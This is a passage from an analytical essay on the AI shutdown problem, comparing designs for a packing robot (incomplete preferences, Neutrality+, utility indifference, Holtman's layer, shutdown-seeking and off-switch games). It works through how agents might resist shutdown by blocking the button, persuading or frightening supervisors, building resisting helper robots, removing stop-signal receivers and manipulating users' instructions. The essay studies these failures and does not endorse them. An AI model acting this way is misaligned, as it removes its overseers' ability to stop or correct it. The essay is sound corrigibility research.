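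- X leaves one more box unpacked than Y but saves five units of energy, so it ties with Y at 0.2 and wins at 0.5.
- Z leaves one more box unpacked than Y but saves two units, so it ties with Y at 0.5 and loses at 0.2.

The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But any chance of Z makes a mixture of X and Z worse than Y at 0.2, so no mixture is better than Y. Evren's *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (2012) studies sets in which every function respects the agent's strict preferences. The planners below follow that stricter rule.

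Gaps can also come from doubt about the facts. The economist Truman Bewley modelled an agent with one utility function and a set of probability estimates. The agent prefers X to Y only if X does better under all of the estimates. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in beliefs, as opposed to indecisiveness in tastes. Suppose the packing robot has several world models, and their estimates of the chance that blocking the button works range from 0.5 to 0.9. Resist beats Allow only when that chance is above 0.6, so neither plan is better under every model and the robot can't rank them. But if experience narrows the range to between 0.85 and 0.9, Resist is better under every model. A gap that comes from ignorance closes as the robot learns, so it is a poor basis for getting the robot to allow shutdown.

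### A price for each shutdown time

With the right set of costs, a designer can write POST directly into the cost module. Let T(x) be the task cost of a trajectory x that ends after step l. We add a price kₗ for stopping at that time, which may be positive or negative:

C(x) = T(x) + kₗ

The planner considers every possible list of prices, and prefers one trajectory to another only if it costs less under all of them.

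If two trajectories end at the same time, each list adds the same price to both, so the planner prefers the one with the lower task cost. If they end at different times, the early one has the lower total cost under some lists and the late one under others, so the planner never ranks them. Even a hundred extra boxes wouldn't make the planner prefer the late shutdown, because some list prices it more than a hundred units above the early one. The planner only has to check whether the lengths match and, if they do, compare the task costs, so it doesn't have to go through the infinitely many lists.

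This works in every case only if the prices are unlimited. If no two prices can differ by more than 5, a late run that leaves six fewer boxes unpacked than an early one has a lower cost under every list, so the planner prefers it. A designer who can cap the total task cost at M can safely limit the differences to some number above M, just as a fixed button charge above M is enough.

### Why the robot may still resist

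Allow and Resist are lotteries, so the planner multiplies each price by the probability of stopping at that time. The cost of Allow minus the cost of Resist is:

(1.8 + 0.9k₁ + 0.1k₂) − (1.2 + 0.1k₁ + 0.9k₂) = 0.6 + 0.8(k₁ − k₂)

If early and late shutdown have equal costs, Resist has a total cost 0.6 lower than Allow. If late shutdown has a cost one unit higher than early shutdown, Allow's total is lower by 0.2. Because the two cases rank the options differently, the planner has no preference, and if it picks at random it resists half the time.

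A button charge no longer helps. A charge of c changes the difference to 0.6 − c + 0.8(k₁ − k₂), which can still be positive or negative however large c is. A charge of 1,000 would stop the original robot, but this one would keep choosing at random.

The designer could delete every list except those that assign a late shutdown a cost more than 0.75 higher than an early one. The robot would then choose Allow, but only because the costs now act as a reward for early shutdown, and that reward would have to grow with the size of the job.

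No other choice of prices or weights can solve this for a robot that also satisfies POST for lotteries. A planner that requires agreement among expected costs always obeys Independence, and such a robot can't be neutral without breaking it. Consider two lotteries:

- X: a 90% chance of an early shutdown with two boxes unpacked, and a 10% chance of a late one with one unpacked.
- Y: a 10% chance of an early shutdown with three boxes unpacked, and a 90% chance of a late one with one unpacked.

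X is better than the other lottery if shutdown comes early and equally good if it comes late, so a neutral robot chooses X. Both lotteries include a 10% chance of a late shutdown with one box unpacked, and Independence requires the robot to keep its preference when we remove that shared part. It must then prefer a guaranteed early shutdown with two boxes unpacked to a lottery with a one-ninth chance of an early shutdown and an eight-ninths chance of a late one. But these options don't have the same possible lengths, so POST for lotteries forbids any preference between them. Dropping Completeness while keeping Independence is therefore not enough to secure shutdown.

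Neutrality needs a further rule, which a designer could also write by hand. The planner would calculate each plan's expected task cost separately for each shutdown time, and prefer X to Y if X's expected cost is no higher for any shutdown time and lower for at least one. Under this rule, it would prefer Allow to Resist. Thornley mentions an unpublished derivation of Neutrality by Sami Petersen that uses a similar rule, applied within each group of trajectories that the agent can rank against one another.

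This rule still leaves many ordinary plans unranked. Suppose the robot can pack one box now, or spend the first step fetching a trolley and pack ten boxes in the second. Packing now is better if shutdown comes early, but fetching the trolley is better if it comes late, so the rule ranks neither plan above the other and the planner needs some other way to choose.

### Choosing between unranked plans

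The planner must first decide which plans to keep. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for this, which can give different results. Suppose plan M leaves 1.6 boxes unpacked on average and uses 4.7 units of energy, so it costs 2.54 at a weight of 0.2 and 3.95 at 0.5. The first rule removes a plan only if another plan costs less at both weights. Neither A nor B does, so M is kept. The second rule keeps only plans that are the cheapest at some weight from 0.2 to 0.5, so it removes M, which isn't the cheapest at any weight in that range.

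Picking at random from the remaining plans matches Thornley's definition of a lack of preference, but it can be dangerous. If LeCun's planner chose between Allow and Resist with equal probability in each of ten rounds of planning, it would have a 99.9% chance of resisting at least once. The odds also depend on which plans the planner's search finds. If 100 of its 300 candidate plans involve resisting and none of the 300 beats another, it has a one-in-three chance of resisting in each round.

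Another rule is to keep the status quo unless something beats it. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and anchovy when it has anchovy, so it never swaps. If the packing robot treats Allow as the status quo, the cost with unlimited prices does secure shutdown, because Resist doesn't beat Allow under every list of prices. The robot also rejects Persuade, and even a way of resisting that loses no boxes, which Neutrality doesn't rule out.

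Unfortunately, it rejects almost everything else too. A faster way of packing that moved the chance of an early shutdown from 0.9 to 0.899 would also fail to beat Allow under every list. Limiting the price differences to 5 would solve this, because the faster method would then need to save only 0.005 boxes on average. Resist changes the chance of an early shutdown by 0.8, so it would need to save 4 boxes, and it saves only 0.6. But if the robot could pack 20 boxes in the second step, Resist would save 15, which is more than 4, so the robot would resist.

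Thornley notes that some choices have no obvious status quo. In other cases the status quo may be the wrong one. If a box accidentally falls on the stop button, a covered button becomes the status quo. Uncovering it would change the odds of an early shutdown, so the robot would leave the box where it was.

The planner could also use a second criterion. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose this way, first narrowing the options to those that no other option beats and then picking by some other criterion. Whether the packing robot with prices resists depends on the second criterion. If that criterion is expected task cost, the robot chooses Resist, and its behaviour no longer shows a gap. If it is changing the odds of shutdown as little as possible, the robot chooses Allow, but then the criterion acts as a guardrail.

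### How an optimiser closes a gap

A designer might never choose any of these rules, because ordinary optimisation software applies one without anyone noticing. As Dubra and colleagues point out, maximising one utility function that respects the agent's preferences leads to one option that no other beats, while using the whole set of utility functions finds all such options. LeCun's planner returns a single sequence of actions, and the output doesn't show that other sequences were unranked against it. If the software returns the same sequence every time, an observer who defines preference by behaviour will conclude that the robot prefers it.

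Gradient search adds to the problem because it needs a single number to minimise. The simplest way to get one is to average the costs under the different weights. If the weights are spread evenly from −5 to 5, they average zero, so the averaged costs are the original 1.8 for Allow and 1.2 for Resist. Resist has the lower cost, so the robot resists every time, even though the set of costs had a gap.

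The search could instead accept only changes that lower the cost under every weighting. It would then stop at the first plan for which no such change exists, which might be close to where it started. The starting plan would act as the status quo, even if the software had picked it arbitrarily.

### Asking a person

The planner could also stop and ask a person. Benavoli and colleagues study this in an assistance game, where a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a new plan, keep the status quo by doing nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

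Here the gaps are in the person's preferences. Suppose a warehouse manager cares about both packing and energy but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. The people who compare answers from language models usually have to pick one answer, and can't reply that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone forced to choose in this way combines the two utilities using a weight that varies randomly around a usual value, t. Their Lemma 4 gives the approximate probability that this person picks A over B:

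P(A) ≈ Φ(d / (τ|d₁ − d₂|))

Here d₁ and d₂ are A's advantages over B on the two utilities, d is their weighted average, using the usual weight, and τ² = t(1 − t)/s. The weight varies less when s is larger. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability.

When t is 0.6 and s is 24, the manager picks A about 16% of the time if A is one unit worse than B on packing and one unit better on energy. To the robot, the manager looks like someone with a single utility who slightly prefers B and often makes mistakes. If the robot is sure that B is worth 0.2 more, it expects to lose about 0.03 by asking, so it doesn't ask. But the manager has made no mistakes, and always picks the better plan when one is better on both utilities.

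Proposition 5 applies when the person can leave options unranked and the robot keeps the two utilities separate. If the person is rational, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on one utility without being worse on another. The proposition assumes that the robot pursues only the person's utilities, that asking has no cost, and that the person keeps the status quo unless the new plan is better. The assumption about cost matters because, in the paper's single-utility model, a robot that knows the person's utility won't defer if asking has any cost. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who make real mistakes.

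Even where the result holds, the robot is allowed to ask but not required to. If the robot knows both utilities and neither plan is better, going ahead without asking isn't dominated either.

The claim looks too strong for a robot that is uncertain about the utilities. Suppose the new plan is equally likely to be three units better on packing and one worse on energy, or one worse on packing and three better on energy. The manager would keep the status quo in either case, because the plan is worse on one utility. But on average the plan is one unit better on each, so going ahead without asking dominates deferring. The published proof treats deferring as if it secured the better result on each utility separately, but a person who must accept or reject a whole plan can't secure that.

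Benavoli and colleagues also show that a robot can learn gaps from people. From 100 choices among 60 options, their statistical model recovered two hidden utilities well enough to explain the choices. A cost module could learn its set of weightings this way, but it would learn the gaps that people have. A manager who can't compare boxes with energy may still have firm views about when the robot should stop, so learned gaps wouldn't necessarily produce POST.

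### What happens over many choices

Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, such as the money pump described earlier. Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents can avoid these strategies by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent drops every plan that another available plan beats. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was unacceptable at an earlier step if another remaining plan was acceptable then.

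In the packing robot's money pump, the second swap would give the robot a late shutdown with one box unpacked. This is worse than the late shutdown it started with, which had no boxes unpacked, so it refuses the swap and keeps the early shutdown.

Petersen's agent can make a new plan at every step instead of sticking to one, which suits LeCun's planner. The agent still needs a record of the options it has passed up. One version of the result assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That may be false for a stop button, because people may press it when they see what the robot is about to do. A second version, in which the agent reasons backwards from the end, doesn't need this assumption.

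Refusing to swap raises another worry, known as trammelling. Each choice rules out some later ones, so after enough choices the agent might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its options, because every plan that was acceptable at the start stays acceptable. If options turn up that the agent had never considered, some trammelling can occur, but in decision problems without chance events, at least as many options stay open as there are groups of comparable options. Under POST, options with the same shutdown time form a group, so at least one option stays open for each time.

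In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth questions whether such preferences help with shutdown. The agent may be free at the start to choose a plan in which someone presses the button or one in which nobody does, but once it has chosen, it carries out that plan and may stop people from changing the outcome. Petersen replies that an agent that picks B once from A, B and an improved A hasn't shown that it prefers B, since it might pick the improved A next time. An agent that finds several shutdown times acceptable also has no reason to mind if probability shifts between them, and Thornley's proposal requires that it not mind.

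Wentworth then restates the requirement in terms of behaviour: the agent must never spend resources to change whether someone presses the button, but must still spend them to get better results whether or not it is pressed. This is a better test than whether the cost contains a gap, since the packing robot with unlimited prices has the widest possible gap and still resists half the time if it picks at random. Petersen agrees that the rule for avoiding bad trades isn't enough for shutdown, and leaves that to Thornley's other conditions. At the time of the exchange, Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent with both the rule and those conditions would behave.

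Another commenter gives a case that applies to the packing robot. Suppose the robot can choose between a guaranteed late shutdown with one box left unpacked and an early shutdown with two left unpacked, which it can later exchange for a late shutdown with none left unpacked. A robot that foresees the exchange never accepts the first offer, because the second can lead to a better late shutdown. It therefore always arranges an early shutdown first, although it doesn't rank the two offers. The commenter takes this as evidence that such agents will sometimes act to influence the button. Petersen answers that the robot may still end with either the early shutdown or the better late one, so it has no reason to make either more likely. It chooses the second offer because it could get an extra box packed, and it places no value on a later shutdown. Even so, an observer would see the robot change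 its own shutdown arrangements every time it had this choice.

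## Can a complete cost produce the same shutdown behaviour?

A planner with real gaps in its cost still needed a further rule before it would reliably choose Allow. In Thornley's proposal, that rule is Neutrality+. POST puts gaps only between options that differ in which shutdown times are possible, and on Thornley's account competent agents never face such a choice in deployment. Neutrality+ ranks all the remaining options, so the agent's preferences over everything it meets in deployment are complete. The gaps have their effect in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore how likely each shutdown time is.

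If the safe behaviour ultimately comes from a complete ranking, a designer could perhaps write that ranking into LeCun's planner instead of giving it incomplete preferences.

### Adding up over shutdown times

Under Neutrality+, the agent works out a plan's expected utility given each possible shutdown time, adds up the results and picks the plan with the greatest sum. In terms of cost, it picks the plan with the smallest total:

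N(x) = E(F | x, shutdown after step 1) + E(F | x, shutdown after step 2) + …

For the packing robot, Allow has a total of 2 + 0 = 2 and Resist has a total of 3 + 1 = 4, so the robot allows shutdown. An ordinary planner would multiply each term by its probability, which gives 1.8 for Allow and 1.2 for Resist.

Neutrality alone settles that case. The sum matters where Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, such as whether to pack a box now or fetch a trolley first. Suppose packing now yields 1 box in a short run and 3 in a long one, a sum of 4. Fetching the trolley first yields 0 and 10, a sum of 10, so the robot fetches it.

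To add such figures, the agent needs an exchange rate between gains in short runs and long ones. Thornley would set it by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. One gives even chances of a short run that earns $1 and a long run that earns nothing. The other gives even chances of a short run that earns nothing and a long run that earns $1. An agent that is indifferent between them values an extra dollar equally in both kinds of run.

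A designer can also choose an unequal rate. If a box packed in a short run counts nine times as much as one packed in a long run, packing now scores 9 + 3 = 12 against 10 for the trolley, so the robot packs now. It behaves as if an early shutdown were nine times as likely as a late one, and as if it could not change those odds.

Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality, Transitivity, this exchange rate and a weak form of Independence. Suppose X has a greater sum than Y, although Y is better for one shutdown time. Thornley takes a lottery slightly worse than X and shifts small amounts of utility from one shutdown time to another at the exchange rate, until the lottery is at least as good as Y for every time and better for some. The agent is indifferent to each shift. By Neutrality, it prefers the final lottery to Y, so by Transitivity it prefers X to Y.

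### The axiom that breaks

Neutrality+ violates Independence, which Thornley demonstrates with three lotteries. The amounts below treat each unit of utility as a dollar.

| Lottery | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | probability 0.8, $1 | probability 0.2, $6 | 7 |
| Y | probability 0.2, $1 | probability 0.8, $5 | 6 |
| Z | impossible | certain, $1 | |
| Even mix of X and Z | probability 0.4, $1 | probability 0.6, average $1.83 | 2.83 |
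| Even mix of Y and Z | probability 0.1, $1 | probability 0.9, average $2.78 | 3.78 |

The agent prefers X to Y, but prefers the mix of Y and Z to the mix of X and Z. Late shutdowns are rare in X, so Z's poor late result makes up most of the late part of X's mix. Z lowers the late average less in Y's mix because late shutdowns are common in Y. Giving Z a tiny chance of an early shutdown barely changes the figures, so this reversal also occurs among options that the agent could face in deployment.

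The other three axioms still hold among plans with the same finite set of possible shutdown times. Completeness and Transitivity hold because the sum is a single number, and Continuity holds because each average changes smoothly with the proportions of a mixture. Neutrality+ therefore satisfies Continuity but violates Independence, the reverse of a lexicographic planner.

Agents that violate Independence can fall into money pumps, and Thornley considers whether an agent might rewrite its own preferences to avoid them. He expects this to be difficult and resource-intensive. He also expects a neutral agent to choose whichever method uses the fewest resources, and people would probably notice it.

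### Could a planner use this score?

No choice of terms or weights in LeCun's C(s) can reproduce Neutrality+, because a planner that minimises expected cost obeys Independence and Neutrality+ violates it. To imitate Neutrality+, the planner would have to divide the cost of an early shutdown by 0.9 under Allow and by 0.1 under Resist. These divisors depend on the plan's probabilities, but C(s) depends only on the state.

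The score could go one level higher, in the rule that combines the predicted futures. The planner would group the futures by shutdown time, average the total cost within each group and add the averages. A designer could write this rule by hand, with a weight for each shutdown time as the exchange rate, without having to train the robot to choose at random.

The score requires predictions that are hard to make. If a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a late shutdown, a sample of 300 futures has a 74% chance of containing none, yet the average over late-shutdown futures counts as much as the average over early ones. The world model would therefore have to predict what happens given each shutdown time, however unlikely, and it would have the least experience of the unlikely ones. A planner that predicts only one future, such as RoboJEPA's, couldn't use the score at all. Thornley and colleagues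 have tested trained policies, so their results don't show how well a planner using this score would work.

#### Shutdown times as evidence

Thornley compares neutral agents of this kind to expected-utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect the odds of each shutdown time. A designer could apply this by making the planner treat the shutdown time as fixed by someone outside the world model. The totals for Allow and Resist are still 2 and 4, but the two methods give different results when the shutdown time is evidence about something else.

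In one of Thornley's cases, adapted from Soares and colleagues, an agent that makes money is about to see a coin toss. It will have earned $2 before any shutdown. After a bad toss, it will run longer but earn nothing more. After a good toss, it has an 80% chance of an early shutdown, and otherwise earns another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is good, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 20%.

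| Plan | Early shutdown | Late, bad toss | Late, good toss | Late average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 0.4, $2 | 0.5, $2 | 0.1, $5 | $2.50 | 4.50 |
| Build robot | 0.1, $2 | 0.5, $2 | 0.4, $5 | $3.33 | 5.33 |

Under Neutrality+, the agent builds the robot. The robot can't make a good toss more likely, but it ensures that more of the long runs follow good tosses, which raises their average. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent can also raise the same average by arranging to shut down early after bad news.

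A planner that treats the shutdown time as fixed from outside has no reason to build the robot. The coin is fair whichever shutdown time the planner considers, so a long run is worth $3.50 on average with or without the robot, and even the smallest building cost is enough reason not to build it. Treating the shutdown time as fixed also works for the agent that took successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If the shutdown time gives the agent no information, the only effect of resisting is to lose a paperclip in the first step.

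However, holding the shutdown time fixed requires a causal world model. A model trained on records of past shutdowns learns what usually accompanies a long run, such as satisfied customers. It may be unable to predict what would happen if someone ordered a shutdown and the robot kept running anyway.

Thornley defends Neutrality+ without this change. The agent can manage the news only if it can commit itself in advance, because once it has seen the toss, resisting is again a costly shift that it rejects. A planner that replans every few actions would have to do this by building a device that acts later. If the robot costs $1, the sum for building falls to 3.33 and the agent doesn't build it. Any price above about 42 cents is enough to prevent this.

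Thornley also replies that a neutral agent would choose a cheap, obvious robot over a more expensive hidden one, even if the obvious one made immediate shutdown almost certain. He adds that where making a commitment takes few resources, the agent would mostly arrange to switch itself off after any news except the best. He calls this fairly benign. It is safer than resisting shutdown, but a warehouse robot that did this would pack little and would be causing its own shutdown.

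### What ignoring the odds costs

An agent that ignores how its actions affect shutdown can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100, but stealing makes an early shutdown very likely.

| Plan | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected balance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | probability 0.01, $1 | probability 0.99, $101 | $100 | 102 |
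| Steal | probability 0.99, $2 | probability 0.01, $102 | $3 | 104 |

The agent steals, although working would leave its user with $97 more on average. An agent that maximised the expected balance would work, because a shutdown would greatly reduce that balance. The threat of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent. Fixing the shutdown time from outside doesn't help, since stealing still brings in an extra dollar with either shutdown time.

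Thornley replies that any agent that doesn't do everything people want will sometimes choose badly, and that this one at least lets people switch it off. They can then retrain it to dislike theft. If that dislike lowers the value of stealing by $2, the sum for Steal falls to 100 and the agent works. The correction doesn't have to grow with the $100 at stake later, because the $100 is the same under both plans.

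This is a good answer for thefts of a dollar, but it is weaker where one reckless act does lasting harm, because retraining happens after the act. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, warns that people might not survive discovering a flaw in an agent's goals, even if the agent is corrigible.

A related weakness involves successor agents. Suppose the designer counts unpacked boxes at the end of the day instead of at shutdown, and the packing robot can spend its first step starting a second robot that packs all three boxes. No boxes are left unpacked whichever shutdown time occurs, so this plan's total is 0, compared with 2 for Allow. The first robot still stops when told, but the second keeps packing. Thornley answers that exact copies would be neutral too, but this doesn't apply if the second robot is a different machine. The designer could count a run as finished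 only when every helper has stopped, as *Human Control* does.

### Compensating the robot for stopping

Other designers have sought the same indifference to shutdown by changing the reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several ways of doing so and illustrates them with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges to be over 18. It loses a point for asking for someone's ID, and another if a human, who checks 1% of the guests, finds a mistake. Later it serves drinks at the bar, gaining a point for each drink if the customer has a wristband and losing one if not. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband.

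One remedy is to reward the robot for serving drinks according to whether each guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't change that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't work when people want an event to give them actual control. A stop button has to work when someone really presses it, whatever would have happened under another policy.

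Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, keeps the real button and gives the robot a balancing reward for stopping. In the packing example, this reward is worth two boxes. Allow then has a cost of 0 at either shutdown time and Resist has a cost of 1, so the robot allows shutdown. The reward grows with the job, so the designer doesn't have to guess its size in advance.

The agent's behaviour also depends on when its expected reward is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that gives the agent the reward it would expect if it carried on from the point where it meets the button. The agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids that point, or by turning itself into an agent that has no button. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

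Even with the right compensating term, the agent plans as if the shutdown order will never come. Thornley objects that it will make long-term investments that it almost certainly won't be there to complete. With a 99% chance of early shutdown, the packing robot would still fetch the trolley, because it compares only what each plan achieves if the robot isn't shut down early. Comparing plans this way also violates Independence. The lotteries X, Y and Z prove this, because their results under late shutdown are enough to produce the same reversal.

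A robot that ignores the possibility of a shutdown order also has no reason to keep itself able to obey one. *Human Control* notes that it may neglect equipment used only for shutdown and build helpers that don't stop. Thornley counts avoiding this problem as an advantage of his own proposal, but neutral agents share much of it. If the packing robot could pack an extra box by removing the radio that receives the stop signal, it would do better at either shutdown time, so Neutrality+ favours removing the radio. The robot also has no reason to mend a loose wire to the stop button, because the repair would take time and only make an early shutdown more likely. Thornley recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms as a safeguard against accidental resistance. These would reduce the danger, but the robot would still have no reason to maintain them.

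#### Fixing the order instead

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, handles repairs and helpers better. The planner looks for a plan that does well both in a world where the order comes and in a world where it doesn't, ignoring any effect the plan has on whether the order comes. It incurs a penalty, k, if it fails to stop when ordered, and pursues its normal task if no order comes.

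Persuade, the plan to talk the person out of giving the order, now wastes a step in the second world and gains nothing in the first. Mending the wire and making sure that its helpers will stop both help the robot avoid the penalty. Neutrality+ provides neither incentive, because under it the robot ignores the probability of shutdown, whereas under causal indifference the robot ignores only the probability of the order. But the penalty k has to be larger than whatever the robot could gain by carrying on after an order, so the problem of choosing the right penalty returns.

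*Human Control* finds another omission, which is that the agent has no reason to keep people properly informed. A robot could obey every order and still leave its supervisor unaware of the fault that ought to prompt one. The paper therefore asks for three things:

- Obedience: the system and all its helpers shut down whenever the person says so.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping.
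- Caution: shutting the system down would do no harm on balance.

The last condition rules out a robot that makes itself indispensable, for example by holding up a shelf that would collapse without it. The paper proves that an agent that meets all three conditions has non-negative expected value for the person. Causal indifference meets the conditions only if we assume that an indifferent agent leaves people vigilant and stays safe to switch off.

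A designer could impose the three conditions as constraints, and the paper proves that this works if any plan satisfies them. However, two of them, vigilance and caution, refer to what the person really values. The paper concedes that a designer who could write those values down could have the machine pursue them, and would have much less need for orders.

#### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman builds the compensation into a safety layer around an agent's existing goals. In his example, an agent runs a car factory that can make ten cars at each step. Petrol cars are worth 2 each and electric cars 1, but once people press a button to end petrol production, each petrol car is worth −2. By default, people press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can make nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

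In Holtman's simulations, an agent without the layer lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to. For one level of lobbying power, he varied the value of electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay, at 2 it didn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Fixed rewards for shutdown have the same problem, since they must be set almost exactly right to keep the agent from trying to influence the press.

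The layer has the agent calculate the balancing term when the button is pressed. People can then choose its new goals as late as they like, and the agent gains nothing by trying to influence their choice. The layer covers changes of goal as well as shutdown, while most of the other designs cover only shutdown.

Holtman proves that, in a large class of simplified worlds without hostile forces, the layer satisfies all five formal criteria set by Soares and colleagues, including the one on successor agents. Advanced agents tend to protect their utility function, which here includes the layer, so the agent has a reason to protect the layer's main parts. Thornley nevertheless groups Holtman's agents with Armstrong's and says that they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. He cites the 2015 analysis by Soares and colleagues, which predates Holtman's design,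 so the criticism doesn't address the proof. Holtman does report finding, in later work, an agent that meets every criterion and is still less corrigible than people would want.

The simulated agents predict their world perfectly, but LeCun's planner would have to estimate the payment with its critic. If the robot could influence the order at no cost, any error in that estimate would again give it a reason to do so.

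### A cost that rewards shutdown

A designer can make shutdown the lower-cost outcome instead of balancing the two outcomes. Thorstad lists *Shutdown-seeking AI*, a 2025 paper by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among the technical strategies for the shutdown problem. Under the recipe described earlier, with a cost of 1 per step, Allow has an expected cost of 1.1 and Resist 1.9. This cost fits LeCun's C(s) without changing the planner, and the ranking obeys all four axioms.

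However, provoking the shutdown order is certain to end the run after one step, so it has a cost of only 1. To get any work out of the robot, people would have to keep the switch out of its reach and press it only when the boxes were packed. The robot would then pack in order to be switched off. But if it could get switched off sooner by frightening its supervisor, it would do that instead.

A shutdown-seeking robot would mend a loose wire to its stop button without being asked, which a neutral robot would not do. It would still fall well short of corrigibility. It would have a reason to prevent a correction that made it want to keep working, because its present cost rises with every extra step. It would also have no reason to make its helpers stoppable unless the cost included their running time.

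### Doubt about what people want

The remaining approach makes the robot unsure of its goal instead of changing its attitude to shutdown. The assistance game described earlier, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as the off-switch game, is an example. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that such a robot has an incentive to preserve its off switch because it treats a person's use of the switch as evidence against carrying on.

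Suppose the packing robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its second step is worth 2 to the person and a 20% chance that the step does damage worth 5. Carrying on has an expected value of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and switching off has a value of 0. Letting the person decide has an expected value of 1.6 if the person always decides correctly. The robot ranks the options by expected value, so its ranking is complete and obeys all four axioms.

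This incentive depends on how the robot's doubt compares with the person's reliability. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 1.6 − 2.6e, which is better than carrying on when e is below about 38%. If the robot comes to think that the chance of damage is only 1%, this threshold falls to about 2.5%. A robot that learns a lot about the person may therefore stop deferring, and it will do so just as readily if what it has learned is wrong.

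Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the person supervising a robot sometimes errs, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about the person's utility. A neural network that returns a single best estimate isn't enough. This is a problem for LeCun's design, because its cost module returns one number with no measure of uncertainty. A robot that treats its fixed intrinsic cost as the definitive measure of what matters can't learn from a stop order that the cost is wrong. The designer would have to replace some fixed terms with uncertain ones and have the robot treat orders as evidence about them.

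Thorstad, who uses this approach to argue that a request can change an agent's mind, refers readers to Sven Neth's 2025 paper *Off-switching not guaranteed* for the case against it. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction. On this approach, disobedience is sometimes correct, and the agent decides when. Holtman adds that an agent that learns its goals from people has an incentive to manipulate them into changes that make high scores easier to get. He suggests putting his layer on top of such an agent as an emergency stop.

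The approach covers other parts of corrigibility besides shutdown. While the robot is uncertain, it has reasons to keep the switch working and to welcome correction, and any successor it builds to serve the same person could inherit those reasons. All of these reasons weaken as the uncertainty shrinks.

*Human Control* describes a chatbot that is no longer in doubt about what its user really values. It manipulates the user's instructions about whether to shut down, then does the opposite of what the user says. Because it knows the user's values, it still shuts down whenever it should, and the user benefits. But if those values changed so that being obeyed was what mattered, the user would be better off with no chatbot at all.
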